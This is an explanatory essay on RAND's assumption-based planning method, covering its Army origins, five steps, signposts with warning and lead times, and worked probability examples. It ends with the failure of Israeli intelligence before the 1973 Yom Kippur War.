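# Assumption-based planning: signposts and hedges for plans that may meet the wrong future

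## Plans built on one expected future, and RAND's alternative

Assumption-based planning is a method for finding where a plan depends on the future turning out a particular way, and for deciding beforehand what to do if it does not. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institution in California, began developing it for the United States Army in 1987, and planners in business, higher education and public utilities have since adopted it. The method examines a plan's *assumptions*, which are the assertions about the future on which the plan rests, whether or not anyone has stated them.

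Any large plan rests on many assumptions, most of them harmless. For decades the US Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) lists some ways this could have stopped being true. The Soviet threat could have vanished, an enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Americans to leave, or public opinion at home could have forced a withdrawal. The Soviet threat did vanish. Dewar and colleagues write that planners would not have picked this as the most plausible change, and that when it came, organisations across American national security had to modify or replace plans made for the world they had expected.

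### Trend-based planning

The Army usually prepared for the future through what the RAND researchers call trend-based planning. Planners gather data on trends and extrapolate them, select the trends that matter, and use these to build a picture of the future, typically one "most-likely" world with a few variations. Then they plan for that world. Dewar and colleagues describe this as working from the outside in, because planners first decide what is likely to happen in the world at large and only then consider how it will affect their own organisation. The approach has the advantage that the projected world is plausible in its details and anyone can follow how the present leads to it. It was also reasonable during the Cold War, when the political landscape was stable and most change came from technology, which planners could project.

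Dewar and colleagues think the trend-based approach is sound when the most likely world has, say, a 50 percent chance or better of coming about. In very uncertain times the chance is much smaller, because a projected world needs many trends to hold at once. If five independent trends each have an 80 percent chance of continuing, the chance that all five continue is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so even the most likely world will probably not arrive. A company may accept such a gamble for a high return, but Dewar and colleagues write that strategic risks are "anathema" in national security planning, so they call the trend-based approach dangerous.

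The 50 percent figure is only a rule of thumb, because the break-even probability depends on how badly the plan does in other futures. Suppose plan A scores 100 in the expected future and 10 in any other, while plan B scores 80 and 60. If the expected future has probability *p*, plan A scores 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average and plan B scores 80*p* + 60(1 − *p*). Plan A does better only when *p* exceeds 5/7, about 71 percent. At 60 percent, plan A is still the worse choice even though the future it is tailored to is more likely than not. If a tailored plan does less badly in other futures, the break-even probability can fall well below 50 percent.

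### Army 21 and the end of the Cold War

RAND ran into this problem in Army 21, the Army Training and Doctrine Command's planning exercise for twenty-first-century doctrine (how the Army means to fight). It looked about 30 years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, a later study for the Army, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed recall that the exercise relied on extrapolated trends, which "even at that time seemed of dubious merit" over such a span. Ben-Horin and Schwarz's *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept* (1988), a critical review that RAND published at the time, proposed splitting the work in two. To plan for the next 10 to 15 years, the Army would study variations on its current doctrine. To plan for the period 30 to 40 years out, where projections are "necessarily highly speculative", it would compare a range of visions.

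James Dewar, a mathematician at RAND, and his colleague Morlie Levin instead began with the Army's own concept and asked what it took for granted. An organisation cannot know what the world will be like in 30 years, but with some work it can find out what its current plans assume about that world. *Assumption-based planning for Army 21* (Dewar and Levin, 1992) presents this approach as an alternative to extrapolating trends when developing a vision of the Army 15 to 30 years ahead.

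RAND's researchers had designed assumption-based planning for distant horizons. Two years after they began, the Berlin Wall fell, and Army planners faced a kind of uncertainty in their plans for the next few years that they had associated with the remote future. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), credits that event with starting a long conversation with the Army about how to plan at all. The 1993 report generalised the method for any organisation doing long-range planning. The 2002 book of the same title draws on about fifteen years of applications, including the Army's use of the method to test its own later concepts.

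The Project on Defense Alternatives, a critic of American defence policy in the 1990s, did not accept that the new era was so uncertain. It complained that the decade's major defence reviews had a "fixation on uncertainty" and had lost sight of how safe the country had become. The United States and its long-time allies accounted for 72 percent of the world's military spending. This is a fair warning about how much to spend on precautions, but a weaker objection to the method, since a planner may grant that the country is safe and still not know where the Army will have to serve next. However, a list of things that could plausibly go wrong has no natural end, and Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is strongly averse to risk, which may limit its use in private business.

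### Uncertainty about means and about ends

According to RAND, the kind of uncertainty a plan faces matters more than how far ahead it looks. If the Army were planning for next month, its goals would be clear and the future fairly predictable, so planners would only have to choose the right means. Dewar and colleagues call this situation means-uncertain. If the Army were planning for 2050, it could not be sure what its goals would be, a situation they call ends-uncertain.

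For most of the Cold War, planners could count on the Soviet Union remaining the dominant threat for another 10 to 20 years, so they were usually uncertain about their goals only when planning 25 or more years ahead. After 1989, that uncertainty extended to much nearer years, and a tool built for long-range planning became useful for medium-range and even short-range plans.

Dewar and colleagues aimed the method at uncertainty about goals, partly because planners who are unsure only how to reach their goals have simpler tools, such as trend extrapolation, that may serve them equally well. They also distrust detail when the goals are in doubt. A plan full of schedules and equipment lists makes it harder to consider a different goal, because so much work already assumes the current one. The method is therefore most useful near the top of an organisation, because headquarters has to work out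 its own goals and also sets those of units such as supply depots.

### Five steps and a picnic

Dewar and colleagues illustrate their thinking about precautions with a picnic that rain might spoil, and the example can be extended to all five steps of assumption-based planning. First, the host identifies the load-bearing assumptions (which the 1993 report calls "important"), those whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. One is that the day will stay dry. Second, the host picks out the vulnerable assumptions, those that a plausible event could break within the planning horizon, the furthest date the planning considers. The assumption of a dry day is vulnerable because rain is plausible. Third, the host chooses signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. One could be a forecast of rain, which Dewar uses in a similar example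 about dinner on a restaurant patio. Fourth, the host looks for shaping actions, taken now to keep the assumption from failing, though the only one Dewar and colleagues suggest is asking for divine intervention. Fifth, the host takes hedging actions, which prepare now for the failure: clearing a space indoors, deciding who will carry what, and putting the barbecue under the eaves. The host doesn't need to carry the table inside until it starts raining.

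Assumption-based planning tests an existing plan, such as the host's picnic, rather than creating one, so Dewar calls it a "post-planning" tool. It gives planners signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions, but no account of what the organisation should do if all its assumptions hold. Dewar and colleagues left that out on purpose. If every assumption holds, there is little reason to change the goals and only ordinary planning about means remains. Covering that planning would draw attention away from the goals that are in doubt.

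The drawback is that the method needs a plan worth testing. RAND once applied it to an early stage of the Army's modernisation strategy, a ranked list of every equipment improvement the Army might want, with no limit on cost. The results were disappointing because the list covered almost anything that could happen, so it revealed almost nothing about what its makers expected. Once they had cut it to fit a budget, it reflected a much narrower view of the future and contained assumptions that could be identified. Finding assumptions, especially unstated ones, is the hardest part of the method. Dewar and colleagues concede in the Force XXI study that a new organisation is at a disadvantage because it has no plan yet to examine.

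### Planning for the worst case

Planners who distrust the most likely future have often planned for the worst one instead. In American Cold War strategy, the worst case was a war in Central Europe that escalated to a nuclear exchange between the superpowers. Planners treated other conflicts as "lesser-included cases", assuming that forces able to fight that war could handle anything smaller. According to the Force XXI study, this assumption was questionable even then, and after the Soviet collapse no remaining threat was large enough that preparing for it would cover all the others.

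The 1993 report raises an objection that would hold even if such a threat existed. Planners who combine all the known dangers in a single world and write one detailed plan for it lose track of which action answers which danger. Imagine an army that prepares for a world in which a rival has matched its long-range weapons, its allies have closed their bases, and unrest at home ties down its troops. If the allies then reopen their bases, some of the army's preparations become a waste of money, but its planners cannot tell which without starting the planning again. In assumption-based planning, every signpost and every action belongs to a particular assumption, so when one danger recedes the planners know which precautions to drop and which to keep.

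Although planners know less about later years, a worst-case plan of this kind also covers them in as much detail as the early ones. Dewar and colleagues prefer a plan of near-term actions and signposts that leaves later decisions until the goals are clearer.

If a plan has *M* vulnerable assumptions, there are 2^*M* − 1 combinations in which one or more of them could fail, so ten assumptions produce 1,023. Dewar and colleagues tell planners to work through the ten single failures and ignore the combinations unless a particular one clearly needs attention, because trying to cover them all would paralyse the analysis. This is sensible advice for a workshop, but it can miss the effects of failures that happen together. In an example Dewar and colleagues give, signs in 1985 that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have simultaneously weakened assumptions about nuclear deterrence, the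 location of bases, containment and the future of NATO.

### Deep uncertainty and robustness

Planners often have no agreed probabilities for picking out the most likely combinations. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe decisions under *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the right model of how the world works, the probabilities, or the value of the possible outcomes. The choice between plans A and B depended on *p*, the probability of the expected future. If one adviser puts *p* at 90 percent and another at 40, the same arithmetic leads the first to plan A and the second to plan B, and further calculation will not resolve their disagreement.

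Plan B still has something to offer both advisers, since it gives up only 20 points in the expected future and never scores below 60. It is the more *robust* plan, meaning that it performs acceptably across many plausible futures. A robust plan may not be the best in any of them. Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy comparatively, as one that does reasonably well beside the alternatives across a wide range of futures, judged by the differing values of the people with a stake in the decision.

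Robust decision making, a later RAND method, uses computer models to look for such strategies. Analysts run candidate plans through hundreds to millions of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which each plan does badly, and revise the plans accordingly.

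## Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

Planners can do the first two steps of assumption-based planning, listing the load-bearing assumptions and picking out the vulnerable ones, without a computer model. They read the plan, question the people who wrote it, and imagine what could change.

### Kinds of assumption

An assumption need not be doubtful. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks. It looks like a fact, but they treat it as a judgement because the figure was measured indirectly. They also treat the claim that the Russian army will be the main military threat to the United States as a judgement, though some people would have vehemently defended it as a fact. The judgements an organisation has stopped questioning are the most likely to disrupt it badly, and planners who list only their doubts will miss them.

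Explicit assumptions are those that planners state openly. Some are directed, meaning a higher headquarters imposed them, such as an assumption that NATO will still exist in 15 years. Others are elected, meaning the planners chose them, such as an assumption that no major nuclear exchange will happen in the planning period.

Implicit assumptions, which the plan does not state, can be unrecognised or suppressed. An unrecognised assumption is one that nobody has noticed. Dewar and colleagues found one in AirLand Battle-Future, a draft Army concept for fighting up to 15 years ahead, which assumed that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons. A suppressed assumption is one that people know about but leave unsaid. The same concept depended on the Army still being a separate service 15 years later, which an Army staff would understandably avoid questioning in writing.

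In his 2002 book, Dewar describes two ways assumptions can go unnoticed. An organisation may carry out a plan so successfully that its original assumptions become part of standard procedures, where nobody challenges them. Planning can also create new assumptions. Dewar imagines a manufacturer that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories in a novel way. The rebuilding strains its finances, so the company now depends on interest rates staying stable for three years, a dependence that did not exist when it surveyed the threats it faced.

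### Reading a plan for what it leaves out

A plan would be easiest to analyse if it took the form "the world will have this characteristic, *therefore* the organisation will do this". Few plans are written this way, so Dewar and colleagues advise analysts to start with statements that reflect a choice. For example, an army that stresses offensive operations over defensive ones presumably expects a world in which attacking is advantageous. A promise of soldiers of the highest quality reveals very little about an army's assumptions, because it is hard to imagine a world in which the army would deliberately produce poor soldiers.

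Dewar's 2002 book adds more techniques. One is to search the plan for the words "will" and "must", according to Lessonist's summary of the book, *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026). "Will" often marks a belief about the future, as in "competition will be brutal". "Must" marks an action that the planners think is unavoidable, which points to a belief about their own capabilities and constraints.

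The search is quick but crude. Lessonist wrongly treats every "will" as a load-bearing assumption. The word also appears in "the sun will rise tomorrow" and in "we will stress offensive operations", which announces a decision. The analyst still has to separate forecasts from intentions and then ask what each intention presupposes.

A word search also misses any assumption the plan doesn't state. To find these, the analyst looks for missing "therefores" by trying to connect each action in the plan to a belief about the future. An expensive action with no stated belief behind it suggests an unstated assumption. In Lessonist's example, a company is building a huge factory because its managers think spare capacity will scare off competitors, although none of them has written this down.

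People inside the organisation may dispute an implicit assumption when an analyst points it out. To show that AirLand Battle-Future assumed its long-range weapons would work, Dewar and colleagues had to identify where the concept relied on them, explain how it would suffer without them, and point out that it included no discussion of what to do in that case. Such an argument takes detailed knowledge of the organisation. Once the planners have a list of assumptions, outsiders can help add to it. Dewar suggests showing them the list and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which tempts a newcomer to add something obvious that the planners have missed. Dewar writes that some of the most critical implicit assumptions turn up this way.

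### The negation test

Dewar and Levin first tried the method on Army 21, a long-range planning exercise. The analysts examined the AirLand Battle-Future concept as it stood in September 1990, reading the documents and interviewing the officers who had developed it at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Together they agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit.

To find out which of these assumptions are load-bearing, the analyst supposes that one is false and asks whether the plan would have to change significantly. One assumption on the list was that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. The Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for this, and nobody doubted that it mattered. But the Army would fight the same way if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be militarily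 effective was load-bearing, because without it the concept was in serious trouble. The first example also shows why "important", the 1993 term for load-bearing, was confusing.

The result depends on how strongly the analyst negates the assumption. Dewar and colleagues considered the Army fighting alone "in some instance". If they had instead supposed that the United States would never again have an ally, the Army might have lost its foreign bases in that scenario, and the concept might well have needed rewriting. An analyst should write down the exact failure being tested, because a mild negation can make a load-bearing assumption look unimportant.

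Dewar and colleagues print nine examples from the list and judge, in retrospect, that only the implicit ones are arguably load-bearing. The sample is small, and they had found the implicit assumptions themselves. Still, the result suggests that a staff that reviews only its stated assumptions may be checking the wrong ones.

There is no fixed limit on how many assumptions to keep, though Dewar and colleagues say 2,000 is clearly too many. They advise planners to include an assumption when in doubt and to carry the list from one planning cycle to the next so that it becomes more complete.

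### Asleep for thirty years

In step 2, planners identify which load-bearing assumptions could fail within the planning horizon. They need a horizon because every assumption fails eventually. They look for events or conditions that differ from today, could plausibly occur before the horizon, and bear on the organisation's plans, which Dewar and colleagues call elements of change. It is easy to misjudge whether a change bears on those plans. Swiss watchmakers, for example, produced the first digital watch, decided that it had little to do with their trade, and lost their dominance of the market to the Japanese.

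The analysts gathered these changes for Army 21 with a Delphi survey, a technique RAND had invented to collect a group's opinions without letting one forceful member sway the rest. They asked each participant to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. The sleeper may ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, none of which may depend on the answer to another, and must then guess the Army's roles, missions and way of fighting.

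Sixteen people began the three-round survey, and 14 finished it. In the first round, participants wrote their questions independently. The analysts then circulated everyone's questions, and each participant drew up a new list of ten. In the last round, participants ranked their own questions and explained how each answer would affect the way the Army fights.

Participants in the exercise never have to predict anything. People seldom use one of their ten questions to ask about something they are sure of, so their questions show which changes they think are possible. Withholding the intervening history also makes it harder for them to extrapolate from this year's news. The analysts then compared the questions with their list of assumptions and chose four pairs to explore further. Each pair had a secondary question to make the imagined future more specific.

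| Assumption | Main question | Secondary question |
|---|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? | Can the United Nations now enforce sanctions with military force? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any nation's military threaten the United States or its policies? | Is there a rival superpower able to destroy the United States? |
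| AirLand Battle-Future will cover most of the Army's operations | Has the Army taken on more domestic missions? | Could severe environmental threats lead to American intervention? |
| American long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been major breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport? | Do projectile weapons still dominate the battlefield? |

The matching had no systematic procedure. Dewar and colleagues call it a creative process and admit that it introduced biases, because the people who did the matching had also run the survey or compiled the assumptions. All the participants worked at RAND, and nearly half were Army officers on assignment there, even though Dewar and colleagues advise that outsiders may be better than insiders at imagining change. The survey also cannot produce questions about developments that no participant suspects.

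### Ranking by risk

If too many vulnerable assumptions remain, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking them by risk, which they define roughly as an assumption's importance multiplied by the probability that it will fail within the planning horizon. Suppose planners score importance from 0 to 10. An assumption with an importance of 9 and a 5 percent chance of failing has a risk of 0.45, while one with an importance of 3 and a 30 percent chance has a risk of 0.9, so the planners would drop the first before the second. If an adviser instead puts the first assumption's chance of failing at 15 percent, its risk rises to 1.35 and the order reverses.

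The ranking thus brings back the disputed probabilities that make planning under deep uncertainty so hard. Before this step, planners only had to agree that a failure was plausible, which people can often do while disagreeing about the odds. Dewar and colleagues point out that the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once seemed so unlikely that a ranking might have removed it from the list. They therefore advise against shortening the list at this stage unless planners cannot manage all of it, and they want the organisation's leaders to take part in any cut.

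Planners can narrow the list of assumptions a second time before the laborious work of planning responses. They estimate the effort needed to work out a response to each failure, divide it by the risk, and begin with the lowest ratios. The remaining assumptions can wait for a later planning cycle if the horizon is distant enough.

### Failures that share a cause

Dewar and colleagues advise planners to examine failures one at a time, though they accept that some failures may do more harm in combination than they would separately.

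A small example shows what this can miss. Suppose an army sends a force abroad and supplies it through an ally's seaport and airfield. If either closes, all supplies will come through the other. Each has a 10 percent chance of closing. If the closures are independent, the chance that both close is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

Now suppose there is an 8 percent chance that the ally's government falls and its successor closes both facilities. If each facility still has a 10 percent chance of closing overall, its chance of closing for some other reason if the government survives must be about 2.2 percent, since 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022 is about 0.10. The chance that both close is then 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022², or about 8 percent.

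| | Independent closures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Port closes | 10% | 10% |
| Airfield closes | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one closes | 18% | 3.9% |
| Both close | 1% | 8.0% |
| Share of cases with a closure in which the backup works | 95% | 33% |

Planners who study each failure separately see only the first two rows, which are the same in both columns. They will approve both backups, because each works as long as the other facility stays open, and they always assume it does when they consider one failure at a time. But the force is eight times as likely to lose both supply routes when the closures share a cause.

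Planners could catch much of this without going through every combination. In Step 2 they already record what might break each assumption, so they could group those records by cause and add one imagined world for each cause that breaks several assumptions. Ten assumptions with four shared causes would require 14 worlds instead of 1,023. The Army 21 list had at least one possible shared cause. A rival superpower that matched American long-range weapons could probably also blunt them, which would break two of the four assumptions together, but the analysts developed a separate world for each assumption.

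In *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, Iley and Bil compared the method with a standard engineering analysis that lists the ways a system can fail and the causes and effects of each. They concluded that assumption-based planning has no explicit step for identifying causes. This is a little harsh, since the 1993 procedure pairs every vulnerable assumption with something that could break it. But no step requires planners to check whether the same cause appears in several pairs.

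### Wish lists and awkward assumptions

Step 1 works only if the plan reflects choices. The Army Modernization Memorandum, a list of modernisation items without a budget, did not reflect any. Even a plan with a budget can be hard to interpret, because officials seldom apply one coherent set of criteria when they trade one item against another. Dewar and colleagues warn that the finished plan may rest on a jumble of assumptions, some of which conflict.

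The people involved can also hinder the search for assumptions. In the 1920s the Army bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare, which survived only because some officers were politically skilful. Dewar and colleagues hope that compiling the list of assumptions openly will give such dissenters a legitimate way to make their case. They take no position on whether suppressed assumptions should stay suppressed, but recommend that planners review them from time to time, in private if necessary.

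Secrecy is sometimes justified, since an army has no reason to tell an enemy where its plan is weakest. But a private review excludes the outsiders best placed to notice what insiders overlook. Similarly, requiring leaders to approve any cut to the list stops planners from quietly dropping an assumption, but it gives the decision to the people an awkward assumption is most likely to embarrass.

### Whether listing assumptions improves judgement

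The evidence that listing assumptions improves judgement is thin. American intelligence agencies use a method similar to step 1, the key assumptions check, in which analysts write down and question the assumptions behind their reading of the evidence. It is one of several structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias, which the agencies promoted heavily after they misjudged whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether these techniques worked.

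A RAND pilot study reviewed 63 intelligence documents from 2013 and 2014: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council, and a random sample of 20 by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on four selected issues. Eighteen explicitly used a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. Only one, a CIA assessment, was chiefly an assumptions check. Its writers identified four assumptions underlying a widely shared judgement. They set out the evidence for and against each assumption, considered what would follow if the assumption were wrong, and asked whether it had once been true but no longer was.

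Artner and colleagues thought this analysis was effective, and found that the documents using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others. The comparison is weak evidence for the techniques, because a paper built on alternative scenarios considers several outcomes by design, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for subjects that already needed them. The reviewers did not check whether any document's judgements proved accurate, and they present the study as a model for larger ones.

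The experiments that Artner and colleagues summarise had mixed results, and none tested an assumptions check. In a study that the Joint Military Intelligence College published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation tested a technique in which analysts compare rival hypotheses against the same evidence. The technique reduced the tendency to favour confirming evidence only among participants with no professional intelligence background. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, described two experiments in 2005 in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in their existing views. A team using assumption-based planning could likewise become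 more attached to its plan after finding an answer to every doubt on its list.

*Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, an essay on the national-security website War on the Rocks, suggests expecting little from general-purpose techniques. It argues that a key assumptions check does not make an analyst better at interpreting intelligence reports, which takes deep knowledge of the foreign political system and of how the reports were collected. The essay offers no experimental evidence, but its argument fits the experience of RAND's planners, who needed detailed knowledge of the Army to find its implicit assumptions.

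The best evidence for the method is testimony from its developers. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000 the team suggested to a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The planner seemed taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market turned before the company had finished. Dewar also writes that identifying the assumption about long-range weapons led the Army to change its proposed doctrine (he dates the discovery to 1987, although the 1993 report ties it to the 1990 concept). These cases show that the method can reveal something planners had not noticed, but without a similar organisation that planned differently, we can't tell whether it led to better decisions.

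Even a staff that knows its assumptions may fail to act when those assumptions fail. Rydmark, in *Supporting the Assessment of Assumptions in Command and Control*, describes a 2011 study by Brehmer and Thunholm in which military staffs received information that the assumptions behind their plans no longer held, but did not change the plans in time. A 2008 study of military staffs by Riese and colleagues had similar results. Rydmark suggests that the staffs may have missed the significance of the information because they had no adequate technique for assessing assumptions. Staffs may replan sooner if they identify their crucial assumptions and choose early signs of failure beforehand, though Rydmark calls the results supporting this limited and uncertain.

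## Choosing signposts that warn in time

In step 3, planners choose the signposts they will watch for each vulnerable assumption. A warning helps only if it comes early enough for the organisation to respond and if the people who receive it believe it.

### Requirements for a signpost

Dewar and colleagues say that a signpost must be unambiguous and genuine, and they expect ambiguity to cause more trouble. Suppose a publisher wants early signs that more people are reading. A good signpost, which they take from the business strategist Peter Schwartz, is that new bookshops are opening and surviving for three years. "Interest in books is growing" is too vague, because two managers could look at the same events and disagree about whether it has happened.

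Someone may have a reason to fake a signpost. An enemy can send false messages, a bank robber can wave an unloaded gun, and a buyer can insist that an offer is final when it isn't. Planners should prefer signposts that are hard to fake, though they won't always find any. A government can announce a new missile it doesn't have, but it has to build one before it can fire it in front of observers.

Each signpost should also be tied to a particular way an assumption could fail, so that planners don't collect facts that are merely interesting. Dewar and colleagues imagine an army that spends most of its time cleaning up environmental disasters, such as a nuclear accident. The army's planners only need to know that an accident is plausible and that the government might call on the army to help, whereas a nuclear engineer would want to know the early signs of the accident. One assumption usually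 needs several signposts because it can fail in several ways. Planners can save effort by watching some of them only after another has appeared.

Finally, planners are often the wrong people to monitor signposts. For example, assumptions about foreign weapons matter most to the officers who write doctrine, but intelligence agencies are better placed to check them. Dewar and colleagues therefore want planners to name a suitable monitor for each signpost and make sure that the monitoring is feasible. Without a named monitor, everyone may leave the job to someone else. The economist Thomas Schelling listed dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the sources of surprise, in a foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018).

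### Weapons, peacekeepers and Soviet reformers

For Army 21, the Army held a three-day workshop that developed four imagined worlds, each with one failed assumption. In one, the spread of new weapons technology had made American long-range weapons ineffective. The participants found good signposts for this world, because a foreign country would have to demonstrate technology that defeated precision guidance or stealth, and later field it, and both events would be visible. The usual time between a demonstration and fielding is fairly well known, so after a demonstration the Army could estimate roughly when the assumption would fail.

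Another signpost was a war in which American long-range weapons clearly did not work, but by then the assumption would already have failed. Dewar and colleagues cite the surprise that anti-tank weapons caused in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and conclude that the Army should take some precautions immediately.

The participants had much more trouble finding signposts for a world in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the main international peacekeeper. UN troops had recently deployed to Croatia, but that was a conflict within a country, so it was doubtful evidence of a wider change. According to Dewar and colleagues, even if the UN intervened in all of the next seven conflicts, that would not settle the matter. The participants also considered signs that the Army was turning towards domestic work, such as a worsening economy, violent unrest or a debate about national service.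 Despite a concerted effort, they found no single event that would clearly signal that this world had arrived. Planners can only count each UN intervention as evidence for the change and each American one as evidence against it, and judge when the balance is clear.

Sometimes a political change does have a clear early sign. In a case that Dewar and colleagues retell from Schwartz, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The investment was based on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35 percent of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union. If relations improved and those countries dropped the limit, cheap Soviet gas could bring prices down sharply.

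Shell's planners developed a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and opened up to the West. They asked what would have to happen first, and named several politicians and economists who might lead such a reform, including the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

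This was a good signpost because it was public, hard to fake and early. Eight years later, in 1993, Dewar and colleagues could still write only that the 35 percent limit looked likely to fall. The story does less to show that such signposts generally work, because Schwartz published it in 1991, when the outcome was known, and Dewar and colleagues do not report how many other people Shell was watching or how many of its scenarios never happened.

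### When an action can wait

Signposts help planners decide which actions to take now and which to postpone. The warning time runs from when someone recognises a signpost until the assumption fails. The lead time is how long an action takes to work once started. Dewar and colleagues let an action wait if planners expect a warning and the warning time is at least as long as the lead time. If the warning time will be too short, the organisation should consider acting now. If no warning is likely, the action can wait only if the organisation could complete it soon enough after the failure to help. For example, a florist whose van may break down without warning does not need a spare if the florist can hire another the same day, but a hospital that may lose its electricity without warning needs a generator beforehand.

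The procedure is slightly too strict when the warning is short. Suppose an action takes three years, the warning will come two years before the failure, and the organisation could manage without the action for two years after the failure. Dewar and colleagues would have the organisation consider acting now, because the warning is shorter than the lead time. But if it started when the warning came, it would finish one year after the failure, a delay it could tolerate. So an action can wait if its lead time is no longer than the warning time plus the delay the organisation can tolerate.

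Planners seldom know when an assumption will fail, so Dewar and colleagues tell them to work backwards from the earliest plausible date. If an assumption could fail in 25 years at the earliest and the remedy takes 8 years, the organisation can wait up to 17 years for a signpost, but should then start the remedy even if none has appeared. If the assumption could fail in 20 years and the remedy takes 20, the organisation has to start now.

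The lead time includes the time it takes to obtain money. In the Army's planning system, new plans could not affect the budget for the next two years. If the eight-year estimate leaves out that delay, the remedy takes ten years and the Army can wait only 15.

All this depends on the earliest date when the assumption could plausibly fail, which planners can get badly wrong. A planner in 1987 who expected the Soviet threat to last at least ten more years, and whose remedy would take eight, would have thought there were at least two years to spare. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so even a remedy begun in 1987 would have been four years late.

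### What an imperfect signpost is worth

Most signposts sometimes fail to appear when they should, or appear when nothing is wrong. Suppose planners think an assumption has a 20 percent chance of failing. Their signpost has a hit rate of 80 percent, meaning that it appears in 80 percent of the cases in which the assumption is going to fail. Its false-alarm rate is 10 percent, meaning that it also appears in 10 percent of the cases in which the assumption will hold. In 100 such cases, the planners can expect these results:

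| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption fails | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Assumption holds | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The assumption fails in 16 of the 24 cases with an alarm, so an alarm raises the chance of failure from 20 percent to 67 percent. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 4 in 76, or about 5 percent.

Suppose that a failure costs 50 and that a precaution costing 10 would prevent the whole loss. An organisation that never takes the precaution loses 10 on average (20 percent of 50), and one that always takes it also pays 10. An organisation that takes it only after an alarm spends 2.4 on average on precautions and loses 2 on average from failures it had no warning of. The signpost therefore cuts the average cost by more than half, from 10 to 4.4.

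This assumes that every alarm comes in time. If half of the true alarms come too late for the precaution to work, the organisation suffers the full loss in another 8 percent of cases. The average cost then rises to 8.4, which removes most of the benefit.

A signpost can also help people who disagree about the odds. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of failure at 5 percent and another at 40 percent. At these costs, the precaution is worthwhile when the chance exceeds 20 percent, so they disagree about whether to take it. After an alarm, their estimates rise to about 30 and 84 percent, and both want the precaution. If no alarm comes, their estimates fall to about 1 and 13 percent, and neither wants it. They can therefore agree beforehand to act on the signpost without settling their disagreement about the odds.

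They do have to agree on how reliable the signpost is. They can estimate this from past cases for events that recur, but for something that has never happened they mostly have to guess. Several signposts may provide less evidence than they seem to. If a second, independent signpost with the same rates appears, the probability rises from 67 percent to 94 percent, but if both signposts depend on the same informant, the second may add nothing.

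### The Yom Kippur War

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Israel won the war in 19 days, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died, and the surprise became one of the most closely studied intelligence failures.

Israel's defence relied heavily on warning. An article quoted on the annotation website Hypothesis reports that reservists made up 80 percent of the army and that calling them up and sending them to the fronts took at least two days. It also says that military intelligence had promised in writing in 1972 that five or six days' warning was much more likely. The Agranat Commission (1974), the Israeli state inquiry into the failure, found that this promise was groundless and that the army had treated it as a firm basis for its defence plans.

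Israeli intelligence was confident because of what the commission calls "the conception". It believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on the ground, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. The belief about Egypt came from good sources, and Egypt's leaders had in fact thought they needed that air power.

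By RAND's criteria, the arrival of long-range aircraft in Egypt would have been an excellent signpost. It was unambiguous and hard to fake, and Israeli military intelligence was watching for it. But in 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided on a more limited war. Using the weapons it already had, Egypt would seize a small part of the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, to force a political settlement. Improved air defences would protect its troops. Egypt no longer needed the aircraft, so their absence was not evidence about whether it would attack.

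Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, writes that Israelis also assumed the borders they had held since 1967 were so secure that any attack would fail, and that this would deter their enemies from trying. Sadat's plan did not require defeating Israel, so he could accept a war that Israelis thought made no sense.

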